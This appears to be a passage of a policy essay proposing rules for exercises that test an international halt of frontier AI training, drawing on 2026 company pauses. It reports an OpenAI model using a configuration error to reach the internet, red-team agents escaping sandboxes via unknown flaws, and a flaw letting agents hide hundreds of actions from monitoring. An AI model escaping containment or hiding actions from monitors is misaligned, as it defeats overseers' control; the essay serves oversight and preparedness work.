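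These stops tested how a halt works in practice, which a tabletop exercise cannot do because a player can say "we stop training" and the facilitator moves on. OpenAI's engineers found that some workloads could resume quickly under new controls while others needed to be rebuilt, and the company reported great cost and delays to its research. Anyone drafting a halt order now has evidence that "training" covers many activities, which a company may stop and restart at different times.

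OpenAI has also set up a small-scale stopping procedure. Its monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This makes pausing the default when the teams are unsure, whereas officials in the European tabletops lost time because they had no agreed threshold. But the rule covers only a single suspicious activity inside one company, where the people who receive the alarm have the authority to act on it.

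### The second OpenAI pause, and Anthropic's

In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company paused again. According to the company's account, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

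Before restarting, OpenAI ran what amounted to a demanding technical exercise, in which teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, using previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. Unlike many of the government exercises in oil and nuclear safety, this one had free play and a real chance of failure. But OpenAI itself chose the test, judged the result and decided when it was safe to continue.

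Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said this while OpenAI was holding back training. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed that for several weeks it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of simulated tasks in which a model practices. The two statements are compatible, because a company can withdraw some tasks and go on training the model with others.

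| Company | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier models running code or internet tools in research clusters | From just after the July break-in, with work resuming in stages |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October |
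| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks |

### What outsiders could check

The public knows about these pauses mainly because the companies announced them. OpenAI gave the length of its August training pause but not the dates, and did not report that anyone outside the company had confirmed it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) carries a Reuters report that the company announced its October restart on the 23rd, so the public learned of it 22 days late, a delay twice as long as the pause. Such a delay hardly matters when a company is repairing its own systems, but in a joint halt, a rival that had stopped because OpenAI had stopped would have remained idle for those three weeks while OpenAI was training again.

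Two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, did get a closer look at OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Their review shows that a company can let outsiders examine sensitive systems, though they were not checking whether training had stopped. In any halt, a company whose agents can evade its monitoring may be unable to confirm, even to itself, that all the forbidden activity has ended.

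There is no particular reason to doubt that the pauses happened. OpenAI admitted embarrassing failures along with them, and a made-up delay would have been unlikely to impress investors. But governments that distrust each other would want better evidence than a company's own account.

### Why one company's stop does not test a halt

When OpenAI paused, it decided for itself which training was dangerous, when to stop and when to start again. In an international halt, companies with different systems would need a common definition of the forbidden work. "Our latest models intended for deployment" is clear enough inside OpenAI, but a Chinese developer could not use that phrase to decide which of its own runs to stop. Governments would also have to agree on when the halt would begin, the conditions for restarting, and what to do about a company that refused to stop.

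The motive for a halt would be different too. OpenAI's own agents had escaped, so it benefited directly from stopping to repair its defenses. A halt might require a company to stop because of a danger in another company's laboratory, even if it believed its own work was safe. Anthropic's statement in August suggests that companies might first disagree about whether to stop. Anthropic and OpenAI are in the same country and were looking at similar risks in the same month, yet they disagreed about whether a pause was necessary.

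The pauses were also too short to test how a company or country behaves when it is losing its lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. On that estimate, a two-week pause would use up about 8 percent of the American lead. The estimate is rough and dates from November 2025, and the true loss was probably smaller because other work at OpenAI continued. Pressure to restart would grow as a halt went on, and nobody has yet observed that pressure over months.

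The oil tests of the 1980s are a reason to doubt that the engineering is the hard part and that coordination only takes a few telephone calls. AST-5 tested the logistics, which worked, but not the companies' willingness to supply the oil. Similarly, the AI pauses show that a willing company can stop some of its training within days or weeks, but they provide little evidence about an unwilling one.

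### The US–China incident channel

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping ended a summit in Washington on 25 September 2026, and the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two countries are home to most frontier developers, so a working channel between them would be more useful for a halt than one between almost any other pair of countries.

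The announcement alone does not show that the channel works. WHO still fails to reach many participants by telephone in its long-running Exercise Crystal. A halt would also require more of a channel than sharing news of an incident does. One government would have to send a request to stop, the other would have to pass it on to companies that could obey it, and evidence that they had stopped would have to come back.

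The title of Yang (2026), *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, makes a useful comparison. A missile hotline lets leaders clear up misunderstandings about each other's intentions, whereas the International Health Regulations require a government to report a disease problem at home that it might prefer to hide. A government whose leading AI company had lost control of its agents would have similar reasons to delay, and a channel without a duty to report would let it choose when to disclose the problem.

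### Two plans for a crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, gives the fuller account of how governments could prepare. It argues that competition between the United States and China makes binding agreements nearly impossible in normal times. A crisis could change that quickly, as Chernobyl did for nuclear safety, but only governments that had prepared could use the opportunity well.

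They recommend that diplomats draft agreements in advance and keep them ready. The main obligations would be fixed, while other parts could be adapted to the crisis. National emergency powers would take effect under defined conditions, and developers would build in ways to shut models down. Their example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases used in cooling. A full draft existed years before governments were ready to adopt it. This is good evidence that a draft saves time in negotiation, but weaker evidence that it would help with an emergency measure that has to work within days.

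Wilkinson and colleagues also suggest that governments could postpone difficult questions about enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty until they approve the agreement. That would make drafting easier, but the same questions would come up during the crisis. The IEA's members took a similar risk when they put off deciding how to settle disputes over the price of shared oil.

Exercises are a small part of the paper. It recommends scenario exercises, tabletops and wargames to help decision-makers build "muscle memory," particularly for explaining a crisis to the public and working with other countries, but it does not propose a standing program. Chatham House held a diplomatic tabletop with the group AI Safety Asia in Geneva on 7 July 2026, four months after the paper appeared, but a single event cannot show whether anyone fixes the weaknesses it reveals.

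Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement for the halt itself. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the total number of calculations, or FLOP, used to train a model.

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training would be prohibited.
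- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, it would need the coalition's approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²², it would be free.

The prohibited level is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as many calculations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because better methods can produce a more capable system with the same number of calculations.

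Inspectors would enforce the limits by watching the chips. The draft bans groups of more than 16 H100s, a common AI chip, or their equivalent outside monitored sites. If each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at half its capacity, 16 of them would perform 8 × 10¹⁵ a second. A hidden cluster of that size could reach 10²² operations, above which a run needs approval, in about two weeks. It would need about four years to reach 10²⁴, above which runs are forbidden, so inspectors would have time to find it.

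Unlike the 2026 pauses, this proposal includes a definition that applies to every company and a way for outsiders to check compliance. But the coalition would first have to locate the world's existing AI chips and give inspectors access to them, which nobody could improvise in a crisis. Scher and colleagues say that measures must be ready for negotiation and rapid adoption once leaders decide to act, and they acknowledge that the political will does not exist yet. Even with a finished text, officials would need to find out whether inspectors could reach the chips in time and whether a company would obey the order.

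## Rules to stop an AI halt exercise program from decaying

Exercises could show whether a halt would work, but only if they stayed hard enough to reveal a failure. This section proposes rules for keeping them hard. No government has adopted these rules, and they draw mostly on experience with oil, nuclear and health exercises, so they may need to change once someone tries them on AI. They assume that several governments have agreed on what a halt would cover, and that a small permanent office with its own budget runs the exercise program.

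Existing law gives such an office few rules to work from. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain binding requirements to stop anything. None fully explains how several parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when work may resume. Early exercises would probably reveal missing rules as often as mistakes by the players.

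### Participation: count what people do

In a decayed program, governments would send delegates from their AI institutes and companies would send people from their policy teams. The attendance list might grow every year without including anyone who could stop a training run.

The exercise office could list the functions that a halt needs, perhaps nine in all. It would count a function as exercised only if the person who would perform it in a real halt performed it in the exercise.

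1. A government duty officer receives a warning and confirms that it is genuine.
2. An official with legal authority decides whether to order a halt.
3. The government sends the order to the companies.
4. Each company's duty officer confirms that the order is genuine.
5. An executive with authority over training approves the stop.
6. Engineers stop the work and save its state and logs.
7. The data center or cloud operator confirms that the chips are idle.
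8. An outside evaluator checks that confirmation.
9. The official and the executive decide when work may restart.

A country that sent 30 delegates but activated three functions would score three out of nine, five points fewer than a country that activated eight functions at home and sent nobody abroad.

The list includes cloud operators and data centers because a developer might refuse to stop. Perez identifies six places where someone could interrupt a running AI agent, from the model down to the processors and the power supply, and notes that different firms usually control them. No law in force covers the servers, the processors or the power supply. Perez writes about finished systems, but a training run also needs processors and electricity.

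Some governments would find that nobody clearly holds the authority in the second function. Korean law, for example, lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown of an AI service, so no particular office has to be ready. The exercise office should record missing authority as a failure. Organizers will be tempted to let a player act as if they had it for the day, which would hide the most important finding.

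Perez's data suggest that this gap matters. Two language models coded 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and in 632 of them a stop was possible but did not happen. Legal authority was the missing element in 506 of the 632. For physical harms and AI agents, however, the technical ability to stop was more often missing. The result depends on how one classifies harmful content such as deepfakes, and the data do not measure readiness to halt training. They are still a reason to test both legal authority and the technical ability to stop.

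The main drawback of this rule is that it takes up senior people's time. Ministers and chief executives could take part once a year, and their deputies could take part in the other exercises. A government could evade the rule by appointing a deputy who does nothing except attend exercises, so evaluators should check that the deputy has the same powers in a real halt and was on the duty roster on a randomly chosen earlier date.

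The exercise also has to last long enough to involve senior people. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that technical staff who want a pause should need only one intermediary to carry it out, but longer pauses should require increasingly senior approval. Under such a system, an exercise that ended after an hour would test only the junior staff's part. Organizers could skip ahead to the third day in the scenario and ask for an extension.

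### Scenario: keep the disagreement in

An easy AI scenario would begin with an obvious catastrophe. Everyone would agree that a model had escaped, and every company would welcome the halt. The players would practice the procedure without having to decide whether to use it, much as the oil planners did in 1983.

An independent panel, with no members from the ministries or companies being tested, should choose the scenario. Each annual exercise would include two of three difficulties: disputed evidence, a participant that refuses to stop, and serious commercial loss. The panel would draw both by lot in the first year. Each year after that, it would include the difficulty left out the year before and draw the second by lot from the other two. Any two consecutive exercises would then cover all three difficulties, and players could never predict the full combination. American nuclear plants already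 have to vary their scenarios over a fixed cycle, though their staff know more about what is still to come.

A recent case shows what disputed evidence might look like. On 12 June 2026 the U.S. Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's most capable models, one of which the company had released to the public three days earlier. Perez reports that the government cited a way to bypass the safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models had similar abilities. It could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, ending on 1 July, after training a filter that blocked the bypass.

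A scenario based on this case would make officials decide how much evidence to show a company that thinks they are wrong. It would also test whether they notice that their order would stop far more than they intended.

The panel could model the refusing participant on the fight against Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in 2008. Security companies and internet registries contained it through voluntary cooperation. Perez quotes a participant as saying that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do, because they'd quit." In a halt exercise, one company might agree to stop only if a foreign competitor stopped first. To represent the commercial loss, the panel could set the halt a week before a company's major release, while a competitor outside the agreement kept training. An exercise can't reproduce the fear of losing real money, but it can make officials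 decide whether to compensate the company or grant it an exemption.

The panel could choose the remaining details using the engineering method that Jackson and McKay adapted for emergency exercises. Planners map each part of the response, list the ways it could fail through planning, equipment, personnel or outside causes, and estimate how likely and serious each failure would be. In an AI halt, companies might read the definition of "training" differently, a stop command might miss one cluster, the only executive who can approve the stop might be on a plane, or a network failure might cut off a data center. The panel could start with real failures from the 2026 pauses.

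Government AI institutes have much of the expertise the panel needs, but their current staff may be the wrong people to serve on it. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give these institutes formal duties in an AI crisis, which would mean the exercises test them too. The panel could instead recruit former staff or experts from a country that is not taking part that year.

With an independent panel, the participating governments would lose some control over what they might have to admit in front of others. They could try to regain it by calling an awkward scenario unrealistic. The panel should remove an element only for safety or security reasons, and it should publish the other objections after the exercise. Controllers could also weaken a required dispute by settling it themselves after ten minutes, so a dispute should count toward the requirement only if the players had to resolve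 it.

### Play: stop something real

A halt exercise has decayed when it becomes an annual meeting at which companies only describe how they would stop. Even when a stop mechanism works, people may not use it. Perez describes an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026, in which a man was trapped at the bottom of an escalator and died ten days later. People passed him for more than twenty minutes before anyone stopped the escalator, although there was a marked button beside them.

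The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down systems that they offer to others, but not to demonstrate a shutdown before an emergency. After a real emergency order, a company would have to preserve the model and its operating data and confirm that it had obeyed, and the government would verify its compliance. The bill covers AI systems in use and gives no explicit power to stop the training of a new one.

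The proposed program would combine a large announced exercise each year with smaller unannounced checks, like New York's unannounced hospital drills. It would also require each company to stop and restart a small real workload. A live stop might use 1,000 chips for six hours and follow these steps.

1. An evaluator picks a job from the company's list of running work of the agreed size.
2. The company receives the order, checks that it is genuine and gets the approval it would need in a real halt.
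3. Engineers save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's current state, and stop the job.
4. Evaluators use power readings and chip records to confirm that the chips are idle, and check that the job has not reappeared on other machines.
5. The company gives its evidence that restarting is safe, and the responsible official approves or refuses.
6. After approval, engineers restart the job from the checkpoint and record any lost work.

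Evaluators should pay particular attention to the approval, the search for copies and the restart, because the engineering may be easier. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down AI systems as relatively straightforward if they are contained in data centers. For the restart, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends that technical teams present a safety case, an argument supported by evidence, to the project's board before training resumes. Perez found no law specifying who may approve a return to service.

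Some no-notice checks should use forged orders, which the recipient should refuse. Perez warns that a system that obeys any plausible request is as easy to hijack as to halt. A program that rewarded only fast stops would teach duty officers to skip the identity check. Staff should also complete at least one check a year without their usual AI tools, because a real halt might switch those off too.

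A company could evade the live stop by filling the list with unimportant jobs that it had prepared for an easy shutdown. Evaluators should be able to compare the list with the company's full record of running work. Once a year, the company should also stop part of a major run at a time when it would have interrupted the run for maintenance anyway.

### How often a random check reaches each site

Suppose that 12 sites take part, including data centers, company duty desks and government offices. Each quarter the exercise office draws three of them at random for a no-notice check, without regard to earlier draws. Each site then has a 25 percent chance of a check in any quarter, about a 68 percent chance of at least one within a year (1 − 0.75⁴), and about a 90 percent chance of at least one within two years (1 − 0.75⁸).

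The office carries out 12 checks a year, but because some sites are drawn more than once, the checks reach only about eight different sites on average. A strict rotation would reach all 12, but staff at a site checked in January could relax until the next year, and staff at the last three sites would know they were next. With independent draws, even a site checked last week has a 25 percent chance of being checked next quarter. The office could also check any site that has gone two years without a check on an unannounced day in the third year. Drawing four sites a quarter instead of three would raise a site's chance of being checked to 80 percent within one year and 96 percent within two, but would require a third more checks.

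If the sites learn the draw in advance, all these percentages stay the same and the program looks as thorough as before, but the checks no longer measure normal readiness. In an invented example, a site passes 60 percent of checks without warning and 95 percent when it can prepare.

| | Draw stays secret | Sites learn the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a site has a check within a year | 68% | 68% |
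| Chance that a check finds a failure | 40% | 5% |
| Failures found in 12 checks, on average | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| Chance that a given site fails at least once in a year | 34% | 5% |
| Chance that it fails at least once in two years | 57% | 10% |
| Sites that know they can relax this quarter | None | 9 |

The leak hides seven of every eight failures without making the sites any readier. Readiness may even fall, because a site now has to be ready only in the quarters when it is selected.

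The office can make a leak less likely by selecting each site at random on the morning of its check and telling only one person there. It should also compare the results with those of announced exercises. If sites do as well without warning as with it, either they are excellent, the task is too easy, or they knew the check was coming. A sudden jump in the pass rate is another warning sign. If the true rate were still 60 percent, 11 or more passes in 12 checks would happen by chance in only about one year in 50.

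### Evaluation: full access and two reports

Without outside evaluators, each company would grade its own stop and governments would declare the exercise a success. The proposed rule would give outside evaluators access to every person, message, log and power reading they need to judge the functions under test. The exercise office would choose and pay the evaluators.

Leading companies have already accepted part of this idea. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with the same access as employees and a right to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI committed to it, although Perez points out that the arrangement is voluntary and would rest on contracts. The White House accord that six companies signed later that month also recommends an independent external auditor, but has no provision for stopping an AI system. A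 halt program could add stop tests to these evaluators' work. It should move them between companies every few years, because evaluators who stay in one place for long may become reluctant to fail their colleagues.

The evaluators would write two reports. A protected technical report would explain how the stop worked and where it failed, and would go only to people who could repair the weakness or check the repair. A public summary would list the functions that each company and government passed and failed, and any overdue repairs. For example, it might say that a company had stopped its workload on time but failed to prove that the chips were idle, and that one repair was seven months late, without naming the monitoring tool that had failed.

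Full access would be expensive, since evaluators need technical skills and security clearances and their questions would take up engineers' time. Companies could most easily evade it by labeling awkward records as secret. A function should therefore fail if the evaluators cannot see the evidence for it. A company could still withhold a record, but it could not use that record to claim a pass.

### Follow-up: repeat the task that failed

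A halt program could also decay after the exercise. An evaluator might find that nobody at a data center could verify a stop order at night. The company might then write a new procedure, and the office might close the finding without anyone calling the night desk again to test it.

Each finding should have a named person responsible for it, a deadline and a description of the retest. NATO's unfinished repairs show that a tracking system alone does not ensure that problems get fixed. The exercise office would close a finding only after a different evaluator had repeated the failed task, without notice where that is safe, and seen it succeed. Only the office could extend a deadline, and the public summary would still show the original date.

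Retests would add considerably to the workload. In the example above, 12 secret checks find about five failures a year, so retesting each failure once would increase the number of checks by about 40 percent. Even so, a smaller program with retests would be better than a larger one that kept finding the same problem.

A company might try to satisfy the retest with a narrow repair, such as taping the right telephone number to one desk, so evaluators should be free to repeat the task at any site with the same arrangements. The company might also hide weaknesses if it expected a fine for each one. The AI Kill Switch Act would not treat a technical defect as a violation if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it. A halt program could similarly waive the penalty for weaknesses repaired on time and impose a serious one for concealing any.

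### Why the rules depend on one another

Some of the rules can do harm on their own, which is a risk if governments adopt the easier ones and postpone the others. In the earlier invented example, publishing flaws halved the number of repairs when a state could choose an easy exercise but tripled it when a hard one was compulsory. The public summary therefore needs to be paired with the independent scenario panel.

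Other rules also depend on each other. A no-notice check that reaches only a junior officer shows only that someone answers the telephone, so it needs the participation rule. A live stop without outside evaluators produces another company statement that is hard to verify. Retests are of little use if staff at the site know when they will happen. If participants have to pay for every extra check, they will press the evaluators to find fewer failures, so the program needs a separate budget.

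### Will states refuse?

States will probably refuse the full package for now. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the United States has no incentive to limit its AI industry through international agreements when it can regulate at home. They also argue that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training processes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Donald Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation." Domestic regulation is uncertain too. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the American bill was still in committee in late November. It also notes that the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the accident that drew attention to it.

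Practicing a halt does not commit a government to ordering one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) distinguishes a halt from an "Off Switch," the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt on demand. It argues that this capacity would be valuable even to people who doubt that advanced AI will escape human control, because it would also help with other national security problems. This is a good reason for a government to hold exercises at home. It is less convincing for joint exercises between rivals, since each may suspect the other of wanting to learn how quickly its industry could be shut down.

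### Will secrets leak?

Any serious test would leak some information. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their proposal for a verified halt. An exercise needs less information than their proposal does, because evaluators can time a stop and confirm that chips are idle without seeing the model's weights or code. They would still learn where some of the chips are and how the company authenticates orders. A report on failed stops would also help a malicious reader keep a stolen or dangerous system running.

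The protected report reduces this danger, and governments could use their own cleared evaluators for the most sensitive sites, but a foreign government would have to trust people it had not chosen. A pool of experts approved in advance by both sides might help. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) suggests that companies call on pre-vetted outside experts in an emergency, and the same people could evaluate exercises. This would probably be enough between close allies, but because of the secrecy objection, the United States and China could not give each other's evaluators full access until they trusted each other much more.

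### Are live stops too expensive?

A small live stop should be cheap. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,250 each. Spread over four years of continuous use, that is roughly 89 cents per chip per hour.

| Stop | Chip-hours | Cost of idle chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips for six hours | 6,000 | About $5,400 |
| 1,000 chips for a day | 24,000 | About $21,000 |
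| 100,000 chips for two weeks | 33.6 million | About $30 million |

These figures leave out electricity, buildings, staff and the commercial cost of delay. Staff time would probably cost more than the idle chips in the smallest test. But even at ten times the estimate, a six-hour stop would cost about $54,000, which is trivial for a company that trains frontier models.

A stronger objection is that a cheap test may reveal little about an expensive halt. A large run may spread across several buildings and have failures that never appear on 1,000 chips. A six-hour stop also creates none of the commercial pressure of a long halt. Stopping part of a major run during maintenance would test for the engineering failures. No affordable exercise would reproduce the commercial pressure, so players can only argue about it in the scenario.

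### Will participants train to the test?

Companies will prepare for the checks, and to some extent they should. If a company prepares by keeping an authorized person on duty every night, the program has achieved its purpose. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* recommends regular tabletop exercises for AI companies, compute providers and government agencies, partly so that staff remember the emergency procedures.

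Training to the test becomes harmful when the test covers only part of the job. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who warns that legal requirements can create "a sort of false baseline of safety." Companies would meet the standard and stop there instead of competing to be safer. A halt program could have the same effect if its list of nine functions never changed.

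Secret draws, forged orders and changing scenarios make the test harder to memorize. Evaluators could also check the test against real pauses. Whenever a company stops training for its own reasons, they could score how it handles the pause on the same functions and compare that with its exercise scores. If companies that do well in exercises handle real pauses no better than the others, the exercise office should change the test. There were only a few pauses in 2026 and each was different, so it would take years to learn much this way.

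### A minimal version that rivals might accept

The United States and China could start with the channel for AI incidents that they agreed in September 2026 to create. Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), a Russian-language news item from 11 November, quotes U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the two countries were setting it up. Each would use it to tell the other quickly about serious incidents involving its own models. A halt request would be a new kind of message, but they could send it over the same channel.

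The two governments would first need a common form for these messages. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House described a channel for "SI incidents," short for Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence," while China's State Council wrote "AI incidents." The difference is probably harmless in a press release, but a duty officer who receives a message should not have to wonder whether the two terms mean the same thing.

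The minimal program would have four parts.

1. Once a quarter, on an unannounced day, each government sends the other a message marked as an exercise that asks for a halt. The recipient has 30 minutes to answer and two hours to reach an official who could order a halt and the duty desk of one AI company.
2. Twice a year, each government has a company at home stop and restart a small workload. It uses its own evaluators and gives the other government only the times at which the company received the order, confirmed it, stopped, proved the stop and restarted.
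3. Once a year, officials hold a joint tabletop exercise in which each side writes the injects for the other.
4. Each side repeats a failed step within two quarters. Together they publish the dates of the exercises and the combined number of failed and overdue steps.

Rivals might not agree to create the independent panel, but they could write each other's injects instead. Neither side would have much reason to make the exercise easy for the other. Each might use the exercise to embarrass the other, so both would have to keep the discussion confidential and agree in advance which subjects to leave out.

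| | Full program | Minimal version |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Everyone needed for the nine functions | Duty officers, one official with authority and one company on each side |
| Who chooses the difficulties | An independent panel | The other government |
| Live stop | Outside evaluators confirm it | National evaluators confirm it |
| Access to model weights or code | Only where a tested function requires it | None |
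| Published results | By company and government | Combined totals |
| Closing a finding | Retest by a different evaluator | Repeat of the failed step |

The minimal version avoids the foreign access that China would reject and creates no obligation to halt. But it would not prove that either country had stopped anything, because a government could invent the times it reports. Both sides could directly observe only the answers on the channel. They would still learn whether a halt request reaches someone who can act on it, which is worth knowing before they negotiate over inspections.

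This version could decay too, since telephone checks are easy to continue after everything else has lapsed. The agreement should therefore expire after three years unless both governments renew it. Before renewing it, they should show at least one weakness that the program found and that a later test confirmed was fixed. Organizers might report a trivial weakness, so both governments should also review the retest records. If three years of exercises find nothing, the governments should make the program harder before extending it. If the program has worked, they could invite each other's observers to watch a live stop, starting with an old cluster that holds few secrets.
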